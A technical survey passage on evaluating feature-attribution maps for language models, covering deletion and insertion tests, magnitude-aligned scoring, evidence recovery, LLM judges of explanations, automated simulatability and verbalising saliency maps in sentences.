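Most recent work on language models uses tests that alter the prompt but not the model. The deletion test behind the RISE scores reruns the model after each round of masking to measure the probability of the original response. Pan and colleagues mask 5% of the prompt at each step, so a prompt of any length takes 20 steps. Liang and colleagues use the same test, replacing masked tokens with the end-of-text token and rescaling the response's log-probability so that the full prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0.

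If s₀, s₁, …, s_N are the response scores after each of N steps, the area under the curve is

area = (1/N) × [(s₀ + s_N)/2 + s₁ + s₂ + … + s_{N−1}]

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the response is "Paris". A map gives France 0.50, capital 0.30, is 0.10, of 0.06 and The 0.04. The program masks the tokens in that order, with these invented results:

| Tokens masked | Response score | Share of attribution left |
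| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| France | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| France, capital | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| France, capital, is | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| France, capital, is, of | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The area is (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.23. For a map with the opposite order, the test would mask "The" first and "France" last. If the scores went 1.00, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0, the area would be 0.76. Lower is better, so the first map scores better.

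Liang and colleagues also stop the curve from rising. If masking a token makes the response more likely, the program keeps the previous step's lower value. This makes the curves tidier but reduces a map's penalty for ranking a token near the top when that token makes the response less likely.

Insertion runs the test in the other direction, starting with everything masked and restoring the highest-scored tokens first. A good map makes the response score rise early, which gives a large area. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that restoring the top k parts leaves the same input as deleting all the others. In the example, restoring France and then capital gives 0.50 and 0.90, which are the last steps of the reversed deletion curve read backwards. The insertion area is therefore also 0.76, a good result.

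Comprehensiveness and sufficiency make one cut instead of drawing a curve. *Noiser* (2025) describes both. If R is the set of top-scored tokens and p is the probability of the model's original output, then

comprehensiveness = p(full prompt) − p(prompt without R)

sufficiency = p(full prompt) − p(R alone)

If we treat the response scores in the example as probabilities and take "France" and "capital" as R, comprehensiveness is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90 and sufficiency is 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10. A good map has high comprehensiveness and, on this definition, low sufficiency. Some papers reverse sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures.

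Deletion and insertion tests can give different results for the same map when a prompt contains the same information twice. If two sentences each give the answer, masking one of them barely lowers the response score, but adding either one to a fully masked prompt restores it. A map that ranks one of the sentences first and the other last will score badly on deletion and well on insertion.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* tested IG on two sentiment datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, measuring how likely the model was to change its label. On deletion, where higher is better, IG did slightly worse than random scores (0.169 against 0.177 on one dataset and 0.282 against 0.287 on the other). On insertion, where lower is better, it clearly beat them (0.128 against 0.172 and 0.217 against 0.258). The IG maps used only 16 steps, fewer than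 usual, so some of the poor deletion result may come from numerical error.

### Checking the sizes of the scores

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the tokens. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024) introduced magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS) to test the sizes as well. In Liang and colleagues' version, s is the response score after a step and r is the share of the positive attribution that belongs to tokens not yet masked. The program replaces each s with

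s + |r − s|

then limits the result to between 0 and 1, rescales the curve to run from 0 to 1, and takes the area. Lower is better. The formula in Pan and colleagues' appendix has the share already removed in place of the share left, which would penalise even a perfect match. That is probably a misprint, because the two papers report the same MAS values for the older methods.

The three maps below rank the five tokens in the same order if we break the ties in map C to match the other two, so they have the same deletion area.

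| Map | France | capital | is | of | The | Deletion area | MAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

MAS penalises map B for spreading the credit too evenly and map C for putting it all on one token. This is an improvement for someone who wants to use the amounts and not just the ranking.

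However, the response score s drops out of MAS whenever r is larger than s, because s + |r − s| then equals r. This happens at every step for map B, so its 0.46 is the area under its own attribution curve, and it would have scored the same if the response score had fallen twice as fast. For maps that spread the credit too evenly, MAS mostly measures how concentrated the map is.

### Finding planted facts

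Evidence recovery avoids altering the prompt. The researcher uses texts in which the relevant tokens are known and counts how many of them a method ranks near the top:

recovery = (evidence tokens among the top-ranked tokens) / (all evidence tokens)

Pan and colleagues take a long text, hide sentences in it that each give a "magic number" for some key, and ask the model for the numbers. They score a map by the share of evidence tokens that appear among its top 10% of tokens. If 200 of 1,000 tokens are evidence, the top 100 can contain at most half of them, so even a perfect map scores 50%. Liang and colleagues raise the cutoff to 20% or 30% for their longest chains of variable assignments.

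The scores also need to be compared with chance. A random ranking would put about 10% of the evidence in its top tenth. When the question asked for eight magic numbers, four of the seven methods that Liang and colleagues compared recovered less than 2% of the evidence, and the best, DeltaTrace, recovered 13.6%. Results so far below chance suggest that the four methods gave their highest scores to something else, possibly the question, which names the eight keys. The model needs the question to answer, but the researchers hadn't marked it as evidence.

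In a related test, Pramanik and colleagues join a passage from a story to a science passage that answers a question, and use two language models to mark the relevant words in the science passage. The score is the total attribution on those words minus the attribution on the story. On 2,000 such texts, IG had a negative score with all four models they tested, between −0.28 and −0.41, meaning it assigned more attribution to the story than to the relevant words.

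The order of the methods may well be right, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The paper normalises the attribution on each text to add up to 1, and HETA's attributions are never negative, so the difference can't be more than 1, but the reported score for HETA on GPT-J is 4.80. The researchers must have scaled the results in a way the formula leaves out.

### Masked prompts are strange prompts

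A prompt with a third of its words replaced by end-of-text tokens is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the response score falls, the cause may be the loss of information the model was using, or it may be the unusual input itself. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) calls this the out-of-domain issue and treats it as a basic limitation of deletion tests on images. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this makes such tests unreliable for language models, which may even refuse to answer if the text is too unnatural.

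The same distortion affects every method, but it can favour some over others and so make the comparison unfair. DeltaTrace's baseline, for example, consists of end-of-text tokens, and Liang and colleagues' deletion test masks with the same token. DeltaTrace therefore estimates almost exactly what the test measures, an advantage that methods with another baseline, or none, don't have. In *Jacobian Scopes*, IG's lead on one translation task disappeared when the researchers changed the replacement for deleted tokens.

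Another reply is to change the input more gently. For images, Martino and Tschiatschek compute MAS with a blurred copy of the image as the reference, and they skip any image if blurring it doesn't lower the network's confidence. For text, soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency mask tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. These versions use every score in the map instead of applying a cut-off, but they introduce another problem.

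### Keeping the amount of text equal

In the soft version of sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the prompt. The program then measures the distance between the model's predicted probability distributions before and after masking. If D₀ is the distance when every token is masked and D is the distance for the partly masked prompt, soft sufficiency is (D₀ − D) / D₀, or zero if that is negative. Soft comprehensiveness masks the high-scored tokens instead and divides the resulting distance by D₀. Higher values are better for both measures.

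Soft sufficiency favors maps with higher scores overall, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients (IG) kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores did better because they left the model about four times as many words.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects this by raising every score in a map to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π. For example, if two words have scores of 0.81 and 0.09, their average is 0.45. With α = ½, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, and the average rises to 0.6. The ranking of the words stays the same, and any two maps with the same target keep the same number of words on average. The program repeats this for 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the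 area under the curve.

After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both of the smaller models tested, as they should. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, since random scores averaged 0.377 on Llama 3.1 70B, above IG's 0.366. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. The paper doesn't settle whether the maps are poor or the model needs so much context that prompts with few words left can't separate good maps from bad ones.

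The paper acknowledges that the correction also doesn't make the altered prompts look natural, and its results suggest that this matters. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, every method had a comprehensiveness above 1.5 with one of the two smaller models. A value above 1 means that masking part of the prompt moved the model's predictions further than masking all of it, which is hard to explain as a loss of information. These large values dominate the average over five datasets. Grad-ELLM, the paper's new attribution method, has the best average with that model but would come fourth without BoolQ.

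### Was the planted fact the one the model used?

Jacovi and Goldberg object to judging maps by people's idea of the right evidence, and their objection applies to evidence recovery. Pan and colleagues keep only examples that the model answered correctly, but a correct answer doesn't show where the model got it. *From Plausible to Actionable* stresses that language models can answer from what they learned in training and ignore the text they are given.

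How serious this is depends on the task. A magic number is arbitrary, so the model can only get it from the prompt. HotpotQA's questions are about real people, films and places, and a model may have learned some of the answers in training. A faithful map would then give the supporting sentences little credit and score poorly on the recovery test, even though it is correct. The deletion test handles this case better because it directly measures how deleting text affects the model.

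Even with magic numbers, the marked evidence is broader than what the model needs. Pan and colleagues count every token of the hidden sentence as evidence, including words such as "the" and "is". A map that highlights only the key and its number therefore gets only a partial score, though it may be the more accurate explanation.

### Seven methods on HotpotQA

Liang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on 48 HotpotQA questions show how far the tests can disagree.

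| Method | Evidence recovery (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | MAS (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttnLRP | 87.50% | 0.1548 | 0.2493 |
| DeltaTrace | 85.42% | 0.0275 | 0.1002 |
| IFR | 85.42% | 0.0745 | 0.1655 |
| FlashTrace | 75.00% | 0.0331 | 0.1276 |
| Context length probing | 64.58% | 0.1013 | 0.1895 |
| Masking one part at a time | 35.42% | 0.1333 | 0.2203 |
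| ReAGent | 35.42% | 0.1445 | 0.2351 |

AttnLRP has the highest evidence recovery and the worst score on both other measures. It leads in recovery by only one question, with 42 compared with 41 for DeltaTrace and IFR, so it isn't clearly the best at finding evidence, but it is far from the worst. The other six methods rank in a similar order on all three measures.

One likely reason is that recovery on HotpotQA scores whole sentences, while deletion masks individual tokens. For recovery, the program adds up the positive scores in each sentence, picks the top sentences until they fill 30% of the passage, and counts a question as a success only if it has picked every supporting sentence. A method could find the right sentences while giving its highest token scores to commas and other unimportant tokens inside them. Pan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they measured recovery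 on HotpotQA by counting single tokens in the top tenth, AttnLRP came last of six methods with 18.9%.

The two AttnLRP results may also come from maps that explain different parts of the model's output. The deletion scores that Liang and colleagues list for the older methods match Pan and colleagues' to three decimal places, so they probably come from the same maps. Those maps explain only the tokens of the final answer, whereas Liang and colleagues explained the full response when they tested recovery on HotpotQA. Pan and colleagues' deletion test, however, measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. If the deletion scores do come from their maps, part of AttnLRP's bad score reflects a mismatch between what the map explains and what the test measures, and this table does not show that AttnLRP is unfaithful.

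Rankings can change even within one kind of test, depending on what the program masks. *Tracing the Evidence* runs deletion and insertion tests on a model that reads images and text. On MMStar, a set of visual questions, AttnLRP does better than FlashTrace on both tests when the program masks only parts of the image, with a deletion area of 0.384 compared with 0.394 (lower is better). When the program can also mask text, FlashTrace does better on both, with a deletion area of 0.204 compared with 0.219.

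### Testing the tests

A direct way to evaluate a test is to give it explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for explanations written in sentences. They edited models to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and checked whether each metric preferred the faithful one. The tasks were fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning. All the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline.

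The result doesn't carry over directly because these were not tests of attribution maps, but the design would. A researcher could train a model to rely on a particular word, confirm that it does, and check whether the deletion test ranks the map that highlights that word above maps that don't. Until someone does this for the metrics and language models discussed here, a small difference in deletion area is weak evidence that one map is more faithful than another.

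*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) points out that a raw score doesn't show how a map compares with other possible maps. On HotpotQA, the seven deletion areas run from 0.03 to 0.15. On the task with eight magic numbers, they run from 0.35 to 0.51, perhaps because the response depends on so many tokens that no deletion order makes the curve fall quickly. A score of 0.35 would be worse than every result on the first task but is the best on the second. The paper proposes estimating how a map's score ranks among the scores of the possible explanations. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) suggest using methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, to check whether a metric is reliable.

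Another risk is that developers will build methods to suit the tests. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, study methods that search for the image regions with the best scores under masking. They regard this as an advantage because masking, unlike a gradient, measures the effect on the model. That is reasonable for finding which regions are enough to produce an answer, but a high insertion score is then not independent evidence that the map is faithful, because the method optimised nearly the same quantity. In one of their examples, a better search raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889.

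### Choosing a test and paying for it

The right test depends on what the user plans to do with the maps.

| Question | Test | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the map depend on what the model learned? | Parameter randomisation | One more map for each stage of scrambling |
| Does the response depend on the top-ranked tokens? | Deletion or comprehensiveness | 20 forward passes per map, or 1 for a single cut |
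| Are the top-ranked tokens enough on their own? | Insertion or sufficiency | The same |
| Do the sizes of the scores match their effects? | MAS | Almost none after a deletion test |
| Does the map find a fact known to be in the text? | Evidence recovery | None, but the evidence has to be marked |

A developer looking for the cause of a bad answer mostly needs the deletion test, because the next step is to change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Someone who wants to shorten prompts needs the sufficiency test. The evidence recovery test suits a tool that points users to sources, provided the model couldn't already have known the facts.

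The randomisation check needs few images, but each one takes a lot of computation. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages. Computing a 50-step integrated gradients map after each stage takes 17 × 50 = 850 pairs of forward and backward passes per image, in addition to those for the original map.

Deletion tests can take longer than computing the maps. Liang and colleagues record 21 response scores for each map, one for the full prompt and one after each of the 20 deletion steps. For seven methods and 1,243 examples, this takes about 183,000 forward passes, or slightly fewer if the methods share the results for the full and fully masked prompts. One DeltaTrace map takes roughly as much computation as five forward passes, so testing it takes about four times as much as making it. For IG with 50 steps, the test takes only about a fifth as much computation as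 the map.

Under the earlier assumptions, running the 20 deletion steps on 10,000 maps would take about 27 hours, compared with 7 hours for computing the maps with DeltaTrace. Testing a few hundred maps would usually be enough to choose a method. Testing all of them makes sense only if the user wants to discard individual maps that score badly.

Controlling the amount of retained text takes much more computation. With 19 targets and 15 random samples for each, one curve takes 285 forward passes. A map needs two curves, so it takes 570. For generated text, the evaluation repeats this at every fifth token, so a 100-token response would take about 11,400 forward passes. That is practical for comparing methods on short texts but not for checking maps in everyday use.

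These tests rank attribution methods without explaining what a map means. A good deletion score for the fireboat map would confirm that the network's output depends on the highlighted pixels, but a person would still have to work out what the network detects in them.

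## Language models as judges of explanations

Automatic tests don't measure how an explanation looks to a reader, and studies with readers take time and money. Some researchers therefore use a large language model (LLM) as a judge in place of the reader. The LLM either rates the explanation or uses it to predict what the model being explained will do.

### XAI-Arena

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of models that make predictions from tables of data. Their procedure has six steps:

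1. Train a model. They used logistic regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a small neural network, on artificial data and on three real datasets (breast tumours, customers leaving a telecom company, and house prices).
2. Produce an explanation with one of five methods. SHAP and LIME score each feature's contribution to one prediction. DiCE lists changes to the input that would change the prediction. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature, and permutation importance measures how much worse the model does when the software shuffles a feature's values.
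3. Describe the task, the type of model and the explanation method in words. For a single prediction, add the prediction and some of the feature values.
4. Put this into a prompt that assigns a persona (machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user) and asks eight questions.
5. Collect a score from 1 to 7 and a one-sentence reason for each question.
6. Compare the scores across methods, models, datasets and personas.

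This produced 17,252 sets of ratings. The table gives the averages for the 9,988 sets in which the explanation was text only.

| Dimension | What the judge rates | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | How clearly the explanation is presented | 5.70 |
| Perceived simplicity | How intuitive it is | 5.03 |
| Interpretability | How understandable it is overall | 4.82 |
| Faithfulness | How closely it reflects the model's real reasoning | 4.23 |
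| Task adequacy | Whether it gives enough information to judge the prediction | 4.09 |
| Trust calibration | Whether it helps the user trust the model the right amount | 3.77 |
| Transparency | How clearly it reveals the model's inner workings | 3.03 |
| Actionability | How much it helps with the next decision | 2.89 |

SHAP scored highest for faithfulness, DiCE for actionability, and permutation importance for interpretability. Simplicity scores were 1.84 points lower with the end-user persona than with the developer persona, but faithfulness scores differed little. This is reasonable, because an explanation can be harder for a layperson to follow without being less accurate.

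The study included no gradient maps or large models, so it offers no direct evidence about judging IG on a language model. It is still useful for finding out what a faithfulness rating measures.

SHAP's average faithfulness score was 2.2 points above LIME's, and logistic regression's was 0.8 points above the neural network's. Both differences could be correct, but the prompt names the explanation method and the type of model, so GPT-5.4 could have produced them from what it learned in training about SHAP and logistic regression, without using the explanation. Swapping the names in the prompt would be an easy way to check. Adding a plot also raised the average score on all eight dimensions, including faithfulness, although a plot doesn't make the underlying attributions more accurate.

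Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with two kinds of technical measure. The ratings were almost unrelated to a version of the deletion test, with a correlation of −0.13. Their correlation with stability, or how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, was as high as 0.75. However, GPT-5.4 could not have observed stability, because it saw only one explanation at a time and had no altered copies to compare it with. The correlation probably arose because SHAP was both more stable than LIME and more highly rated, a possibility the researchers also raise.

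### How much the human validation shows

The researchers also paid 48 people £6.50 each to rate six explanations of the predictions that two models made about the same telecom customer. Four of the explanations were text only, two from SHAP and two from DiCE. Averaging the ratings for each of these four on each of eight dimensions gave 32 pairs of human and GPT-5.4 scores, with a rank correlation of 0.693.

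This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. People and GPT-5.4 may agree that explanations in general are clearer than they are actionable, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between explanations. Suppose both ranked the eight dimensions in the same order, with no overlap in scores between dimensions, but ranked the four explanations in opposite orders on every dimension. The correlation over the 32 pairs would still be 0.97.

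Correlations within a single dimension avoid this problem, and they range from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability. But each is based on only four explanations, and two random orderings of four items match exactly one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory and recommend using LLM ratings to complement studies with people, for instance to screen many explanations before a smaller human study. That seems reasonable for clarity or simplicity, but the ratings should first be validated on more than four explanations.

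The scores also depend on which model is the judge. The researchers gave the same 9,988 prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. Claude's faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.71 with GPT-5.4's, and Mistral's had a correlation of 0.57. The correlation between Claude's and Mistral's interpretability scores was about zero.

### An earlier comparison on irises

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and 38 people as judges of explanations. The neural network being explained distinguished two species of iris by four measurements. For each of six flowers, the judges saw a LIME explanation, similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation. They predicted the species and then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 for understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness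 and trustworthiness. The researchers ran each language model 38 times to match the number of people.

All three kinds of judge rated having an explanation significantly differently from having none. GPT-4o also rated LIME and the similar flowers significantly differently on all five measures, while people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any. Part of the reason may be that 38 runs of one model, which are not 38 independent opinions, vary much less than 38 people do, so the statistical test picks up very small differences.

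The objective measure was how often the judge predicted the right species. People's accuracy depended on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not. Wang and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4o failing to evaluate the explanations. But GPT-4o may have classified the flowers directly, since the prompt gave the flower's measurements and the averages for both species. In that case, its accuracy is not evidence about the explanations.

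Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can rate explanations on subjective measures but are not yet ready to replace people. Both models they tested are now old, and newer ones may match people's ratings more closely. They also used only explanations that pointed to the correct species, so they could not test whether a judge would notice a misleading one.

### Predicting the explained model's behaviour

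Ratings measure opinions about an explanation. Automated simulatability instead uses the prediction test that Colin and colleagues gave to people, but replaces the people with a language model called the simulator. The simulator receives some of the explained model's answers and then predicts that model's answers to new questions. It does this once with explanations and once without, and the test scores the explanations by how much they improve the predictions.

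In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) applied this test to IG. They wrote yes/no questions on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring, and recorded how likely two small language models were to answer yes. GPT-4 then predicted that probability for new questions after seeing ten similar questions with their answers. In the IG condition, each of the ten also came with the 25 tokens that had the largest absolute scores. GPT-4 saw no explanations for the new questions.

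Error here is the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Predicting a 72% chance of "yes" when the true figure is 90% gives an error of about 0.10. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With IG it was 0.10 and 0.09, so IG didn't help. Attention weights, the models' own written reasons and contrasting examples didn't reliably reduce the error either.

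Mills and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all by testing it on an artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough description of that model cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could use a good explanation. Ten people who each worked for 40 hours on part of the original task also got no clear overall benefit from any explanation method. On the hiring questions, however, some explanations helped people but not GPT-4.

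The result may still understate how useful IG is. A list ordered by absolute score does not separate tokens that pushed the model towards "yes" from tokens that pushed it towards "no", and it leaves out how much each one contributed. The test measured what GPT-4 could do with a short list of words, which contains much less information than a full IG map.

Later work made these tests much cheaper. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They tested explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's internal values that often correspond to a topic or theme. At that price, a researcher can compare many methods on many datasets, which would be impractical with people.

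### Simulators that solve the task themselves

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* repeats the *ConSim* experiments with other simulators and finds a problem like the one with the irises. A simulator that is good at the task can answer the question itself and assume that the explained model gave the same answer.

To make the task harder, half the test questions were ones the explained model had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On film reviews, the simulators gave the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time without any examples but agreed with the explained model only about half the time, because they were classifying the reviews themselves instead of simulating the model. Telling them to imitate another classifier generally lowered their scores.

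Replacing the class names with "Class 0" and "Class 1" creates a different problem, because the simulator can't classify the text directly and has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. The researchers therefore tried an explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It explained nothing about how the model works, but it beat every real method because it revealed what the labels meant.

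The paper also compares ten attribution methods, including IG. LIME scored highest, but its average lead over each of the others was at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was statistically significant. A simulator that mostly ignores explanations would give the same result, so this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger simulators might use explanations better, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

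In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found larger effects. They gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and another model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage raised the rate of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential token changed the rate by about one point at most. The attribution scores came from altering the text and rerunning the model, not from gradients, but the result suggests that a judge of IG maps should receive scores for whole sentences as well as tokens.

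The models' own step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of their answers the most, by 18 to 24 points. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from helping GPT-5-mini understand the passage, not from information specific to the model being explained.

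This is a problem for work that treats simulatability as a measure of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) assumes that a faithful explanation should let a reader reproduce the model's decisions. Even if so, an explanation that helps a reader do this isn't necessarily faithful, because Llama's reasoning improved predictions for models that had never produced it. Mills and colleagues more carefully call simulatability a necessary condition for an explanation to be faithful and complete, so passing the test isn't enough. Comparing how much an explanation improves predictions for the explained model and for other models would at least show how much of the benefit is specific to the explained model.

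### What a judge can tell from the map alone

Suppose two image networks both label a photograph "wolf" with 90% confidence. One relies on the snow in the background and the other on the animal's face. A judge sees the photograph, the label, the confidence and a heatmap that highlights the face. The heatmap is faithful only to the second network, but the judge receives the same information in both cases, so it has no basis for rating the heatmap differently, however capable it is.

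A language model acting as a judge can assess whether an attribution map is easy to read and whether the highlighted area makes sense as a reason for the label. Given the network's outputs at the input and the baseline, it can also check whether integrated gradients (IG) scores sum to the difference between them. It can estimate a map's reliability from the method used, and such estimates may be right on average, but it can't determine whether a particular map is an exception.

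A judge that relies on plausibility can also prefer the wrong map. For the network that relies on snow to predict "wolf", the heatmap that highlights the snow is accurate and is the one a developer most needs to see, even though it looks like a poor explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) keeps the candidate answers fixed, changes only the accompanying explanations, and finds that plausible explanations can mislead LLM judges, by an amount that varies with the judge and the dataset.

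Asking an LLM judge to rate "faithfulness" may not help. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites research in which LLM judges often followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition they were given. The near-zero correlation with the deletion test in *XAI-Arena* is consistent with this, although deletion tests are an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

Judges can do better when they can work out what the explained system would do. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of decisions made by written rules. In one case, a family was refused public housing because it had too many assets and already owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced them and reapplied would be refused again. LLM judges asked whether the stated reasons were correct approved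 nearly all such explanations, but a strong judge asked whether acting on the explanation would work could identify the bad ones. Rules like these are short enough to read and apply to a changed application. Nobody can do that with the billions of weights in a neural network, so a judge of attribution maps would have to run the network.

### Whether people do any better

A person who sees only the photograph, the label and the heatmap can't tell the two wolf networks apart either, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's reason for rejecting human judgement as a measure of faithfulness. Because people share this limitation, it gives no reason to prefer human ratings to LLM ratings, and agreement with people can't validate an LLM's faithfulness ratings. In *XAI-Arena*, the correlation between human and GPT-5.4 faithfulness scores was 0.8 over the four explanations, but the people had no access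 to the explained models, so both sets of scores could reflect how the explanations looked.

An experiment could separate this shared lack of information from any weakness specific to LLM judges. Researchers would train pairs of networks like the two in the example and replace the backgrounds to confirm what each network relies on. They would then choose photographs to which both networks give the same label with nearly the same confidence. People and LLM judges would say whether a heatmap is faithful to a given network in each pair, with half the heatmaps taken from the wrong network.

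Each judge would do this under two conditions. In the first, they would see only the heatmap and the prediction, and both people and LLMs should be right about 50% of the time. In the second, they could also submit up to ten edited photographs and see the network's output for each. If both groups then did much better, the main problem was missing information. If only people improved, LLMs would be poor substitutes for human investigators even with access to the network. With 200 heatmaps per condition, chance alone would rarely move a score more than 7 points from 50%.

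A judge with access to the network could replace the snow with grass and leave the wolf as it is, which tests the specific explanation a reader would take from the map. A deletion test can only remove pixels in order of their scores. Ten edits by the judge require ten forward passes, half as many as the deletion tests described earlier, plus the judge's own computation.

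## Summaries of attribution maps in sentences and across datasets

Besides rating explanations, a language model can describe an attribution map in a few sentences, so that the reader doesn't have to interpret colours or numbers. This task is called verbalisation. Other programs group or sort thousands of maps so that a person has to look at only some of them.

### From scores to sentences

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) formalise the task in *Saliency Map Verbalization*. An explainer such as IG takes a text W and a model m and produces scores, S = e(W, m). A verbaliser v then turns the text and the scores into sentences, v(W, S). The verbaliser never runs the model, so any error in the map carries over into the sentences. Feldhus and colleagues therefore test only whether the sentences match the map, which they call explainer-faithfulness. Sentences fail this test if they name a word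 that isn't in the text, or if they present a word that counted against the label as one that supported it.

A verbaliser has to choose what to say as well as how to say it, because a sentence about every token would be harder to read than the heatmap. Coverage measures how much of the map the chosen words account for:

coverage = (sum of the absolute scores of the words mentioned) / (sum of all the absolute scores)

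The search-based method in the paper uses no language model. It slides a short window along the text and looks for groups of words whose average score exceeds a threshold. One version accepts only adjacent words, and another allows gaps. The method then combines the best groups with the highest-scoring single words, joins neighbours into phrases, and puts the result into a template such as "The words … and … are most important." Once the IG scores had been computed, this took less than two minutes for 25,000 film reviews on an ordinary processor.

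The instruction-based method prompts GPT-3.5 to explain briefly why the classifier chose the predicted label. The prompt contains that label and the text, with a rounded score in brackets after each word.

### A six-token example

Suppose a classifier labels "The plot drags but actors shine" as positive, and IG gives these invented scores for that label:

| The | plot | drags | but | actors | shine |
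| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.10 |

A faithful summary would be "'Shine' raised the score for 'positive' the most, and 'drags' lowered it the most." A more fluent summary might add "'But' also raised it, because the classifier treats what follows 'but' as the reviewer's real opinion."

A program can check most of this by extracting each claim about a word as a row with a sign and a rank, then comparing the row with the table. "Shine" is positive and has the largest absolute score, "drags" is negative and second, and "but" is positive and third, so every row is correct. If a summary listed "plot" as raising the score, the program would find −0.10 in the table and report an error.

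The table has no entry that matches the clause starting with "because". A classifier that ignores word order and adds up a fixed weight for each word could produce exactly these scores. The fluent summary even has better coverage than the faithful one, at 2.00 / 2.40 = 83% versus 1.70 / 2.40 = 71%.

Testing the added cause requires running the classifier on another sentence, such as "The actors shine but plot drags", which contains the same six words. A classifier with a fixed weight for each word would give it the same score as before, while one that gives more weight to whatever follows "but" should give it a lower score. The test takes one forward pass, but someone has to think of the sentence.

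Researchers have looked for an automatic check on such additions. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed several metrics for explanations written by language models. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, to test whether the added assumptions are plausible. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) reports that perplexity worked poorly on full paragraphs and that a new attempt to use it also gave uninformative results. Even a better version would measure only how natural an explanation sounds, so it would be unlikely to catch the addition in the explanation about "but", which sounds natural.

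### Sentences compared with heatmaps

Feldhus and colleagues tested their methods on ten people with a background in computational linguistics. Participants saw a text with one kind of explanation, guessed which label a BERT classifier had given the text, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. The extracted words in the table came from a separate model trained to pick out important words. The researchers used this model only on the film reviews.

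| Explanation | Film reviews: correct guesses | Film reviews: ease of understanding | News: correct guesses | News: ease of understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG heatmap | 90.8% | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.02 |
| Extracted words | 85.9% | 4.00 | – | – |
| Template sentences | 87.5% | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 sentences | 94.1% | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.77 |

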